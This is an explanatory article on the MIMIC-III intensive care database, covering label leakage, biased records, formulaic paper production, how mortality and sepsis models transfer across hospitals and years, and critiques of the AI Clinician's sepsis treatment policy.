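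A rebuilt patient group could be close in size to the published one and still differ from it. One of the closest matches was to a 2009 study by Hug and Szolovits, which a PhD thesis described in detail. The study had 10,066 patients and the rebuilt group had 10,696, but their death rates were 17.0% and 6.35%, so the two must have differed in whom they included or which deaths they counted.

Johnson and colleagues then ran the same two simple methods on every rebuilt group, without tuning them. The table gives some of their results for predicting death in hospital with one of the methods, which uses decision trees.

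| Patients | Part of the stay used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis and no missing data | First 24 hours | 0.790 |
| All patients over 15 | First 24 hours | 0.907 |
| Random sample of 11,648 adults | First 24 hours | 0.906 |
| Random sample of 11,648 adults | First 48 hours | 0.923 |
| Random sample of 11,648 adults | First 72 hours | 0.931 |
| Adults with only one hospital admission | Whole stay | 0.982 |

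Nearly all patients with sepsis are very ill, so ranking them by risk is harder than telling a dying patient from one recovering after routine surgery. The score also depends on how much of the stay the model sees. The inputs included the last heart rate and blood pressure in the period studied. If that period is the whole stay, the last readings for a patient who died may come from the final hour of life, so an AUROC of 0.98 is weak evidence that the model can predict death in advance.

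Some 2026 papers handle this more carefully. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) treats the first 48 hours of intensive care as the fair test. It reports full-stay results separately and describes them as contaminated, because comfort care orders and the withdrawal of treatment can reveal the outcome.

Two of the studies that Johnson and colleagues examined used data from a five-hour period starting 17 hours before the patient died or left intensive care. Researchers can identify that period only from a finished record, so a doctor treating the patient would not know when it had begun. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a related mistake, in which researchers cut off the records of patients with sepsis when the sepsis begins but keep the full stay for everyone else. The model can then learn to treat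 events typical of recovery, such as coming off a ventilator, as evidence against sepsis.

Logistic regression, the simpler of the two methods, did at least as well as the best published model in 64% of the 38 experiments, and the decision-tree method did so in 82%. Part of that success may come from the mismatched patient groups, as the researchers acknowledge, and many of the original papers were not mainly about predicting death. Still, it is hard to credit the more complicated published models with much of an advantage. The comparison is fairer in four of the experiments, where the original teams had used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition. Their models had AUROCs of 0.818 to 0.860, and the decision-tree method reached 0.846. Only one of their models did better, an earlier one that Johnson had helped to build.

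### Who is in the data

MIMIC-III covers only patients admitted to intensive care at one teaching hospital. It leaves out patients who recovered on an ordinary ward or died before they reached the unit. A model trained on it learns about risk among people whom doctors had already judged to be in danger, and the same signs may not mean the same thing in a general practice.

Ramadan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV data covering the whole hospital, in which 67.2% of patients were recorded as White, 16.2% as Black, 5.9% as Hispanic, 3.5% as Asian and the rest as "other" or "unknown". A model could do badly for Asian patients without much effect on its overall score, so a single AUROC is weak evidence of how well the model works for smaller groups.

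The records also differ between groups. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* reports that in MIMIC-III, doctors ordered fewer tests for women, for Black patients and for patients with public insurance, although the range of tests was similar. Patients who died had more tests than patients who survived. The data cannot show why. There may have been good medical reasons, or staff may have watched some patients less closely. Either way, a model has older information about the patients with fewer tests and may be less accurate for them.

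*A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025) argues that MIMIC suits only a narrow set of purposes, and that researchers may use it for others because few datasets of similar size exist. It also cites a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues in which models predicting death on MIMIC-IV relied on patients' demographic details and treated groups differently by ethnicity, gender and age.

### Thousands of teams and the same patients

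In 2021, Rogers and colleagues reported more than 4,000 MIMIC users in over 30 countries. Even if every team worked carefully, this much reuse would produce some false results. Suppose 100 teams each test a new method that is no better than the old one. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about five will find a difference by chance, and those five are the most likely to publish. MIMIC-III also has no secret test set. A team can change its patient group or its split between training and test patients until the result looks good, and readers will see only the final version.

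Careless or dishonest work makes this worse. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues studied papers based on NHANES, a US national health survey, in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (2025). They described many papers that each linked one factor to one disease without accounting for other causes or for the number of combinations someone could have tried. They warned that paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale, could easily use AI to produce such papers.

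Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for the same pattern across 36 health data sources. They used publication numbers from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the following years, then compared the forecast with the actual numbers. MIMIC was one of nine datasets they flagged for unexpected growth and increasingly formulaic titles. The number of papers naming MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV in the title or abstract grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with a median of 1.2-fold across the data sources. Together, the nine datasets accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about twice the forecast. MIMIC papers whose last author worked in China rose from 381 to 1,017.

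The evidence that MIMIC papers are being mass-produced is suggestive at most. Spick and colleagues did not read the papers, and they point out that publications can grow quickly for good reasons. One sign they cite is that "MIMIC-IV" appeared in 29.1% of MIMIC titles in 2025, up from 7.9% in 2022, but researchers were switching from MIMIC-III to its successor in those years, so some increase was expected. The share of titles containing "mortality" also rose, from 18.3% to 31.1%, which is harder to explain by the switch.

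In 2025, journals began to respond. Two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, started automatically rejecting most papers based on public health datasets, according to DocCheck's *Demokratisierung der Wissenschaft oder Beibehaltung exzellenter Standards*, an article on a German medical website. PLOS makes an exception if researchers have done extra work to show that the result is robust. PLOS's own statement is milder, saying that it now applies common standards for the research question and the age of the data, and asks for a completed reporting checklist. The *Journal of Global Health* requires researchers to declare their earlier papers on similar data, how they dealt with multiple tests and any use of AI.

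These rules may not affect many MIMIC papers. The PLOS statement names no dataset, and the examples in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses* are NHANES, the UK Biobank and the Global Burden of Disease study.

### Open data also exposes the faults

Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in a *PLOS Medicine* editorial excerpted by the health information forum HIFA, argue that open data is a defence against fraud because others can check the work. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices*, reply that the same open datasets are used to mass-produce papers. Spick and colleagues would prefer controlled access and a public plan for each analysis, registered in advance. They flagged MIMIC even though it already has controlled access. Its required course and signed agreement protect patients but do not stop anyone from running many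 pointless analyses. Registered plans might do more, since they would limit a team's freedom to change its patient group after seeing the results.

The case for openness is stronger for honest mistakes. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) audited a public benchmark that pairs chest X-rays with eight disease labels. The public code did not show how the benchmark's makers had produced the labels. The auditors downloaded the same patients' diagnosis codes from MIMIC-IV and worked out a rule that reproduced all eight labels for 10,477 of the 10,479 patients. The makers had taken the codes from one admission per patient and applied them to all of that patient's X-rays. Only 36.0% of the X-rays had labels from the right admission, and 32.0% had labels from a later one. The rule also counted cancer of any organ as lung cancer, and a family history of a disease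 as the disease itself.

Nobody outside a hospital could run such a check on its private records. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that label leakage is at least as common in studies of private data, which usually have less documentation, but they say they cannot test this.

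## Do models trained on MIMIC-III work in other hospitals and later years?

Models trained on MIMIC-III usually work in other hospitals and later years, but less well. In studies that tested them at another hospital, models that predict death lost between 0.03 and 0.10 of AUROC, and models that predict a long stay lost up to 0.20. The risk percentages a model gives carry over less reliably than its ranking of patients, so a hospital can get many more false alarms than it would expect from the published AUROC. The largest loss within MIMIC-III, which covers a single hospital, occurred when that hospital changed its charting software.

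### How one hospital differs from another

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The most obvious kind is a difference in patients. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) compared four intensive care databases and found that 72% of admissions in the Amsterdam database were surgical, compared with 34% in MIMIC-IV. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the same measurements imply the same risk in both places.

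Outcome rates differ too, which is known as target shift. In that study, the share of patients who died in intensive care ranged from 5.5% in eICU, a database covering about 200 American hospitals, to 15.8% in Amsterdam.

In concept shift, the link between the measurements and the outcome changes. Suppose one hospital moves dying patients to a hospice and another keeps them in intensive care until they die. Patients with identical readings would then have different chances of dying in hospital depending on which one they were in, and a model that learned the first hospital's pattern perfectly would still be wrong at the second.

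Hospitals also differ in what they measure and record. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, compared MIMIC-IV with data from the university hospital in Dresden. Lactate was missing for 40% of MIMIC-IV patients but 0.3% of Dresden patients, while respiratory rate was missing for 0.2% in MIMIC-IV and 42% in Dresden. A model that relies on respiratory rate would often have to use an estimated value in Dresden.

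Real hospitals differ in several of these ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference made a model perform worse. In *Understanding Behavior of Clinical Models under Domain Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Rajan and Sattigeri (2018) tried to separate these differences by splitting MIMIC-III into groups. They trained a neural network to detect certain diseases in one group and tested it on another. It did poorly when moved from older to younger patients, from men to women, and from White patients to minorities. However, the team changed the list of diseases along with the patients. The network trained on men learned to detect heart failure and irregular heartbeat, but in women it also had to detect coronary artery disease, so the results do not show how much of the drop in performance came from the change in patients.

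Researchers disagree about whether models should use the pattern of testing, meaning which tests doctors ordered and when. Clifford (2020), in *The Future AI in Healthcare*, counts the use of missing data as a common error because it teaches a model the habits of one hospital's staff. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models on MIMIC-III patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on patients admitted at weekends, when the pattern differs. Models that ignored the pattern did worse even after this change. But the move from weekdays to weekends is a small change, since the laboratory, software and staff training stay the same. When Singh and colleagues simulated a move to an unseen hospital, the advantage of using the pattern disappeared.

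### Later years at the same hospital

MIMIC-III hides the year of each admission, but Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true years for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) under a special data use agreement.

The study took each patient's first intensive care stay and excluded patients aged 15 or under and stays shorter than 36 hours, which left 21,877 stays. Its models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would last more than three days. The 36-hour minimum left at least 12 hours between the prediction and the outcome, to guard against label leakage.

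The team tested the models as a hospital would use them. They trained one version on 2001 and 2002 and used it unchanged for every later year. They retrained a second version each year on the previous year alone, and a third each year on all earlier years. For comparison, they also shuffled all the years together, as researchers without the real dates have to do.

Performance dropped in 2008, when the hospital replaced CareVue with MetaVision. The two systems use different codes for the same measurements. For example, heart rate is item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. A model that used the raw codes lost its heart rate input and received a code it had not been trained on. For predictions of death, the AUROC of the random forest (an average of many decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29, even though the team retrained it every year on all the earlier data. Most of the models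 did not recover quickly.

Nestor and colleagues fixed most of this by hand. They used expert knowledge to sort the 181 laboratory tests and vital signs into 68 groups by clinical meaning, and converted each group to one unit. One group combined both heart rate codes, and another combined glucose from a finger prick, from serum and from whole blood. The table gives the results for predicting death when models were retrained each year on all earlier data.

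| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Automatic substitutes did less well. A standard statistical method that compresses many variables into a few did worse than the raw codes. Software that matched the codes' written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

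With raw codes, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82 when the years were shuffled but averaged only 0.76 on later years, so shuffling hid much of the decline. With grouped variables, the figures were 0.86 and 0.85. A published MIMIC-III score for predicting death is therefore probably a fair guide to performance in later years at the same hospital, provided that the researchers grouped the variables.

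Ten years of changes in treatment reduced logistic regression's AUROC by only 0.01 once each measurement, such as heart rate, was represented the same way throughout the data. But AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not whether its risk percentages are accurate. Nestor and colleagues cite an earlier study of kidney injury models over nine years, in which the ranking mostly held up while the risk percentages became less accurate.

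Researchers without the real dates can use the software change to separate earlier patients from later ones. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) takes only the CareVue patients from MIMIC-III, which gives 34,154 stays between 2001 and 2008 that do not overlap with MIMIC-IV. Training a model on these stays and testing it on MIMIC-IV shows how well it works on later patients, though only from the same hospital.

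### Why the same model gives more false alarms elsewhere

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who will die (its sensitivity) and for 20% of those who will survive (a specificity of 80%). In MIMIC-III, 11.5% of adult patients died. At that rate, among 1,000 patients, the model raises an alarm for 92 of the 115 who die and 177 of the 885 who survive. So 92 of its 269 alarms, or 34%, are correct.

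If the model is used in a hospital where 5% of patients die, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only 17% of its alarms are correct. The last row of the table uses the Amsterdam death rate.

| Death rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
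| 11.5% | 92 | 177 | 34% |
| 15.8% | 126 | 168 | 43% |

The AUROC could be identical in all three hospitals, because it measures only the ranking of patients.

A model is well calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about 34 of every 100 patients given a 34% risk die. If a model trained in Boston gives its alarm group an average risk of 34%, that figure would be right in Boston but twice the true risk at the hospital where 5% of patients die. That hospital can recalibrate the model by using its own recent outcomes to shift and stretch the percentages. Recalibration does not change how the model ranks patients, so it does not change the AUROC, and a good AUROC does not show whether a model needs it.

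Sensitivity and specificity can also change when a model is tested on different patients. *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction of Mortality in Elderly Patients* (2020) reports a model trained on older MIMIC-III patients with multiple organ failure. Its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.866 on MIMIC-III to 0.835 on PLAGH-S, a separate group of patients. But its sensitivity fell from 80% to 73%, and its specificity rose from 76% to 82%.

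Clifford points out that a model that monitors patients continuously has many more chances to be wrong. If a model checked patients every hour with a specificity of 99%, and each hour were independent, a patient who never deteriorated would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm in 48 hours. Consecutive hours resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but a specificity that looks excellent for a single prediction can still be poor for hourly ones.

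### Tests at hospitals that supplied no training data

In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), two of whom helped make MIMIC-III, tested how much results vary between hospitals. They took 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals from the eICU dataset, trained a logistic regression on half of the hospitals to predict deaths, and tested it on each of the others. Within the training hospitals, the AUROC was 0.854 and the number of deaths almost exactly matched the number predicted.

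At the unseen hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43, or from 56 to 143 actual deaths for every 100 predicted. (The paper calls a ratio above 1 overprediction, but by its own definition it is underprediction.) Some of this spread is due to chance. If 8% of patients die, a hospital with 500 stays, the smallest the study allowed, would average 40 deaths but could easily have 30 or 50. The average score across the unseen hospitals was only slightly worse than the score within the training hospitals. A test on many hospitals therefore gives a fair estimate of how a model will perform at a typical new hospital, though its performance at any particular one may be quite different.

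Newer models have similar trouble with percentages. *TWICE* (2026) introduces a model that simulates a patient's possible futures, trained on records from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham and tested on MIMIC-IV and 125 eICU hospitals. Across 17 predictions, its percentages were off by an average of about 5 points on MIMIC-IV and 9 on eICU, compared with about 6 and 8 for the best conventional model. The conventional model had an average of 154 recorded values per prediction at Mass General Brigham, 84 in MIMIC-IV and 55 in eICU. Some of that gap may come from different names for the same test, as in the change from CareVue to MetaVision.

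The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to predict sepsis, had worse results. The organisers released 40,336 patient records from two hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory University Hospital, and kept all the records from a third hidden (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020, *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*). Each team's program had to predict, for every hour of a stay, whether the patient would develop sepsis. The organisers rewarded early warnings and penalised missed cases heavily and false alarms lightly. A perfect program would score 1, and one that never raised an alarm would score 0.

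*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) reports that the winning program scored 0.433 and 0.434 on new patients from the two hospital systems with public data, and −0.123 on patients from the third. By the organisers' measure, the third hospital would have done better with no program. The same was true of the rest of the top five.

Teams' rankings on the two hospital systems with public data correlated closely (0.949), but their rankings on the third system had almost no relation to either (−0.033 and 0.013). When Reyna and colleagues ranked the teams by AUROC instead, the correlations with the third system were 0.938 and 0.947. The most likely explanation is that the better programs still ranked patients by risk better than their rivals did, but raised alarms at a level of risk that suited the first two systems and not the third. The teams couldn't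 adjust that level because they never saw data from the third system, but a hospital that adopted such a program could.

Many programs also made the same mistakes at the third hospital. Reyna and Clifford combined the programs into a voting system, which did better than the individual programs, especially at that hospital.

### How much does training on several databases help?

Rockenschaub and colleagues ran the fullest test of pooling, with 311,400 stays from MIMIC-IV, eICU, Amsterdam and HiRID, a Swiss database. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. When a network was trained on one database and tested on another, its AUROC fell by as much as 0.21. Networks trained on MIMIC-IV or eICU tended to transfer better than those trained on the European databases, particularly between MIMIC-IV and eICU.

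They then trained on three databases and tested on the fourth. The pooled networks did about as well as the best network trained on a single database. Pooling is still useful because a hospital cannot tell in advance which single database will suit it best. The pooled networks usually did worse than networks trained on the test hospital's own data. For predicting deaths, the AUROC was 0.833 with pooled training and 0.861 with the hospital's own data in MIMIC-IV, and 0.791 and 0.842 in the Swiss database.

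The clearest failure was kidney injury in the Swiss database, where the pooled network scored only 0.683, at least 0.14 below a network trained on Swiss data. The recorded rate of kidney injury ranged from 18.6% in Amsterdam to 41.7% in MIMIC-IV, and the researchers could not tell whether the variation came from the patients, the record-keeping or both. They tried five training methods designed to make models transfer better. One raised the Swiss kidney score to 0.754 but lowered the kidney scores for every other database, and none of the five was reliably better than pooling the data.

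Pooling did not fix the percentages either. The pooled networks often overestimated risk, so a hospital would still need to recalibrate them.

The study also shows that an external test can make a model seem to transfer better than it does. A sepsis network trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV. A network trained on MIMIC-IV reached about 0.82 on the same MIMIC-IV patients, who were evidently easier to rank than the eICU patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend that researchers always report this comparison with a locally trained model if they have enough data.

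The value of outside data depends on how many patients a hospital has of its own. Johnson and colleagues compared their eICU model with one trained only on patients at the largest test hospital. After 2,400 patients, the local model had an AUROC of 0.796, still below the outside model's 0.849. In Dresden, by contrast, Bohlen and colleagues found that adding 55,832 MIMIC-IV patients to the local training data stopped helping logistic regression once it had about 500 Dresden patients, and a more complex tree-based method after about 4,250. The eICU hospitals were all American and belonged to the same Philips telemedicine programme, so their data had more in common than Boston's and Dresden's. The Dresden models also used 28 variables rather than 82, so they needed fewer patients for training.

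Bohlen and colleagues also found that simpler models transferred better. Between MIMIC-IV and Dresden, the AUROC for predicting death fell by about 0.06 for logistic regression and about 0.10 for a neural network. The more complex models had more capacity to learn patterns specific to one hospital.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, found higher AUROCs for predicting death in single-hospital studies than in multi-hospital studies. This fits the other results, although the studies also differed in their patients and methods.

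### Live data

All of these tests used completed records that computers had cleaned, but a model in use at a hospital gets data as it arrives. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference this makes. It tested a logistic regression that predicts which inpatients at the University of Michigan will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often spreads in hospitals. The model was trained on admissions from 2013 to 2017 and ran daily on live data from July 2020 to June 2021, but doctors did not see its predictions.

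The AUROC was 0.767 on live data, compared with 0.778 on stored records from the year before. To find out why it fell, the researchers extracted the same patients' records from the research database after the live year ended, and the AUROC on those records was 0.783. The model therefore ranked patients no worse a year later, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the whole drop came from using the live feed, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

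The result was the opposite for calibration. The team measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened (lower is better). The change of year raised the score from 0.163 to 0.186, and the live feed raised it only slightly more, to 0.189.

The live feed's main weaknesses were a fault that stopped it on 10 of 356 days and medication histories that were often incomplete because they took time to reach the database. When the researchers replaced the live medication histories with the stored ones, the AUROC for the first half of the year rose from 0.769 to 0.787. MIMIC-III has no live version, so researchers cannot use it to measure this kind of loss.

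Only 3.6% of alarms were correct in the first year and 2.6% in the second, because fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection. Patients who set off an alarm still had roughly four to six times the average risk, which might justify a simple precaution such as extra hand-washing but not a drug with serious side effects.

### Which predictions carry over

| Prediction | Move | AUROC at home | Loss |
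|---|---|---|---|
| Death, older patients with multiple organ failure | MIMIC-III to eICU | 0.866 | 0.03 |
| Death | MIMIC-IV to Dresden | up to 0.885 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Return to intensive care | MIMIC-IV to Dresden | up to 0.646 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Long stay | MIMIC-IV to Dresden | up to 0.784 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Kidney injury | Amsterdam to eICU | 0.885 | 0.21 |

Predictions of death carry over best, probably because death means the same thing everywhere and failing organs produce similar readings in any hospital. Predictions of a return to intensive care get only slightly worse, but they were not much better than guessing to begin with.

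The length of a stay depends partly on the hospital, because patients leave when a ward has a bed for them and when local custom allows it. A model trained in Boston learns Boston's customs. The loss from Dresden to MIMIC-IV was 0.01 to 0.09, much smaller than in the other direction, and Bohlen and colleagues suspect that the two hospitals decide on discharge differently. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports a similar problem with a model that predicts whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The model had worked well on data from many hospitals but did much worse at a single one, where the decision to admit a child to intensive care depended on local beds, staffing and rules. Models trained on that hospital's own data did well.

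*In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites studies in which MIMIC models for death, changes in blood lactate and the need for a breathing tube still performed well on outside data. The paper cites them to defend its own use of a single hospital, so they may not be a balanced selection.

Some developers train a separate model on each hospital's records instead of transferring one between hospitals. Pacmed Critical, a program that three Dutch hospitals use to judge whether a patient can safely leave intensive care, is trained this way. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* explains that this is slow and expensive, and that hospitals with few patients may not have enough data to do it.

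## Can a computer learn from MIMIC-III how to treat sepsis?

A computer can learn treatment rules for sepsis from MIMIC-III, but the records cannot show whether those rules would save lives. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They estimated that it chose better doses than the doctors had. That estimate has serious weaknesses, and a few months earlier three members of the team had co-written a paper describing most of them. No published trial appears to have tested whether patients with sepsis survive more often when doctors follow such a system.

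### The two treatments

Sepsis, the body's dangerous response to an infection, often lowers blood pressure so far that the organs get too little oxygen. Besides treating the infection, doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, or with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too much fluid can build up in the tissues and harm the organs.

Guidelines recommend keeping the average arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg, but doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors. This disagreement is useful to researchers because it means similar patients in the records received different treatment.

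### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earns the highest total reward. A program learning a game can try millions of moves and see which ones win. Nobody could let a program experiment on patients like that, so the AI Clinician learned from decisions that doctors had already made.

The team took 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III and divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps. They described each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program then grouped steps with similar values into 750 states. A patient's state could change every four hours, and two more states represented discharge and death.

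Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, which gave 25 combinations. The lowest level was no drug, and the other four each covered a quarter of the doses that doctors had given.

For each state and combination, the team used 80% of the admissions to count how often patients moved to each of the other states. The reward was +100 if a patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. There were no intermediate rewards for better blood pressure or other signs of improvement.

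A policy is a rule that assigns a dose to every state. The program started with a random policy and calculated the value of each dose in each state:

value of a dose = the sum, over all possible next states, of (chance of moving there) × (reward on arrival + 0.99 × value of that state)

The factor of 0.99 makes a reward worth 1% less for each step of delay. The program then switched every state to its highest-valued dose, recalculated the values under the new policy, and repeated this until no switch helped. The team left out any move between states if they had seen that move fewer than five times.

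The AI Clinician's policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The team tested it on 79,073 stays from eRI, a database from the same Philips telemedicine programme as eICU. Those patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and under the policy they would have been on them 30% of the time.

### Why nobody could score the policy directly

Researchers can check a prediction of death by looking up whether the patient died. But if the AI Clinician recommends a litre of fluid and the doctor gave none, the record does not show what the litre would have done. The team therefore had to estimate the AI Clinician's results from the records of patients whose doctors had chosen the treatment, a method called off-policy evaluation.

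The simplest method is to find the patients who happened to receive the recommended doses and see how they did. In eRI, the doctors' dose was very close to the recommended one about 36% of the time for fluids and 58% for vasopressors. If fluid and vasopressor matches were independent, both would occur in about 21% of steps, or one in five. The chance of both matching for five steps in a row, or 20 hours of treatment, would be one in 3,125, which is about five of the 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III. Over 13 steps, it would be one in 1.2 billion.

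Matches at different steps are not really independent. A stable patient who needs no drugs will match at every step if the policy also recommends none, so more patients match than this arithmetic suggests, but they tend to be the healthier ones. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found that only 25 of 3,855 test patients in MIMIC-III matched a similar policy throughout. Those 25 averaged 3.7 steps in the data, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients.

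The AI Clinician study used a more refined version of this method, called weighted importance sampling. At each step, it divides the chance that the policy would give the dose the patient received by the chance that a doctor would, and it multiplies these ratios to get the patient's weight. A patient who matched the policy for five steps, with doses that doctors give one time in five, gets a weight of 3,125. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, a single death among only five such patients would lower the policy's score from 100 to 60.

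To avoid giving most patients a weight of zero, the team assumed that the policy would give its recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. But if the 1% is split equally among the other 24 dose combinations, a single mismatch still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

The AI Clinician's policy scored 84.5 on eRI and the doctors scored 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula for converting such scores into death rates. For stays of 14 steps, about the average in MIMIC-III, the doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of 17%, close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score corresponds to a death rate of less than 2%, or 8% without the 1% discount per step.

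The 2018 paper does not claim such a large reduction in deaths, and better doses of two standard treatments seem unlikely to achieve one. According to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce deaths. The method probably overestimated the policy's value.

### Who counts in the score

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a strange result in the 2018 paper's figures. In most of the 500 versions of the model that the 2018 team built, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors.

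Jeter and colleagues blamed the weighting. When a very sick patient gets high doses and dies, the death counts fully against the doctors. If the AI Clinician would have given lower doses, the patient has almost no weight in its score, so the death hardly counts against it.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because only the healthiest patients had gone without drugs. But they argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited this way, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also pointed out that the score leaves out cases where the doctor and the computer disagreed, whichever of them was right.

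The reply explains the strange result, but it also confirms that the method can rank no treatment above treatment. A score can favour milder cases even when it is not based entirely on untreated patients. Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, Celi and their co-author Aldo Faisal, had already found that one of their estimators ranked a no-drug policy first.

### Sicker patients get more drugs

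Confounding by severity occurs when doctors give a treatment mostly to patients who are already more likely to die. This can make the treatment look harmful even when it works. Suppose a drug cuts deaths by a fifth, from 10% to 8% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 10 of 100 mild patients and 90 of 100 severe ones. About 37 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 14 of the 100 untreated patients. The drug appears to more than double the risk of death, although it lowers the risk in both groups.

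A model can avoid this mistake by comparing patients who are about equally sick, so the states it uses to describe them have to capture severity. When Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard program on MIMIC-III, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and the data included almost no untreated patients to compare them with.

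The AI Clinician's team tried to prevent this by allowing only doses that doctors gave fairly often. In their reply, they report that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, at most 5% had received it, so there is little evidence about how patients fare on that dose.

The 2018 paper also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of graph for their own policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three graphs showed a similar U-shaped curve. The patients with the largest gaps were mostly those on very high doses, who were the sickest, so the curve would have appeared however good or bad the policy was.

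Komorowski and colleagues later acknowledged another problem with the graph. It used each patient's average gap, so someone who received a litre too much fluid and then a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

Another choice may have made stopping vasopressors look safer than it is. The team excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. It identified them as patients who came off vasopressors and died within 24 hours of the end of their data. That rule could also exclude patients who died because a doctor stopped the drug too early.

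### What the states leave out

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), also co-written by members of the AI Clinician team, warns that a program needs all the information that guided the doctors' decisions. A doctor choosing a vasopressor dose would want to know about a patient's heart condition and the events of the past 24 hours. The AI Clinician's states include earlier illnesses, but two patients with the same current readings can be in the same state even if one is improving and the other is getting worse.

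How a program groups patients into states can also change the treatments it recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

Komorowski and colleagues defended their model by using it to simulate 2.5 million patient records under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce what happened when doctors chose the doses, but the AI Clinician's advice depends on predicting what would happen under different doses, which the simulation did not test.

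*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag could check such predictions because the patients were simulated. They hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the program while it learned a policy for treating sepsis. The policy looked good when they estimated its value from the simulated records, but did badly when they ran it in the simulator.

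### Four hours is a long time in intensive care

Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost immediately. Jeter and colleagues point out that a patient's pressure could collapse and recover after a vasopressor within a single four-hour step. The average for that step might look normal, so the program could learn that patients with normal pressure need vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system with one-hour steps, and showed a patient who had low pressure for many hours while their version recommended no treatment.

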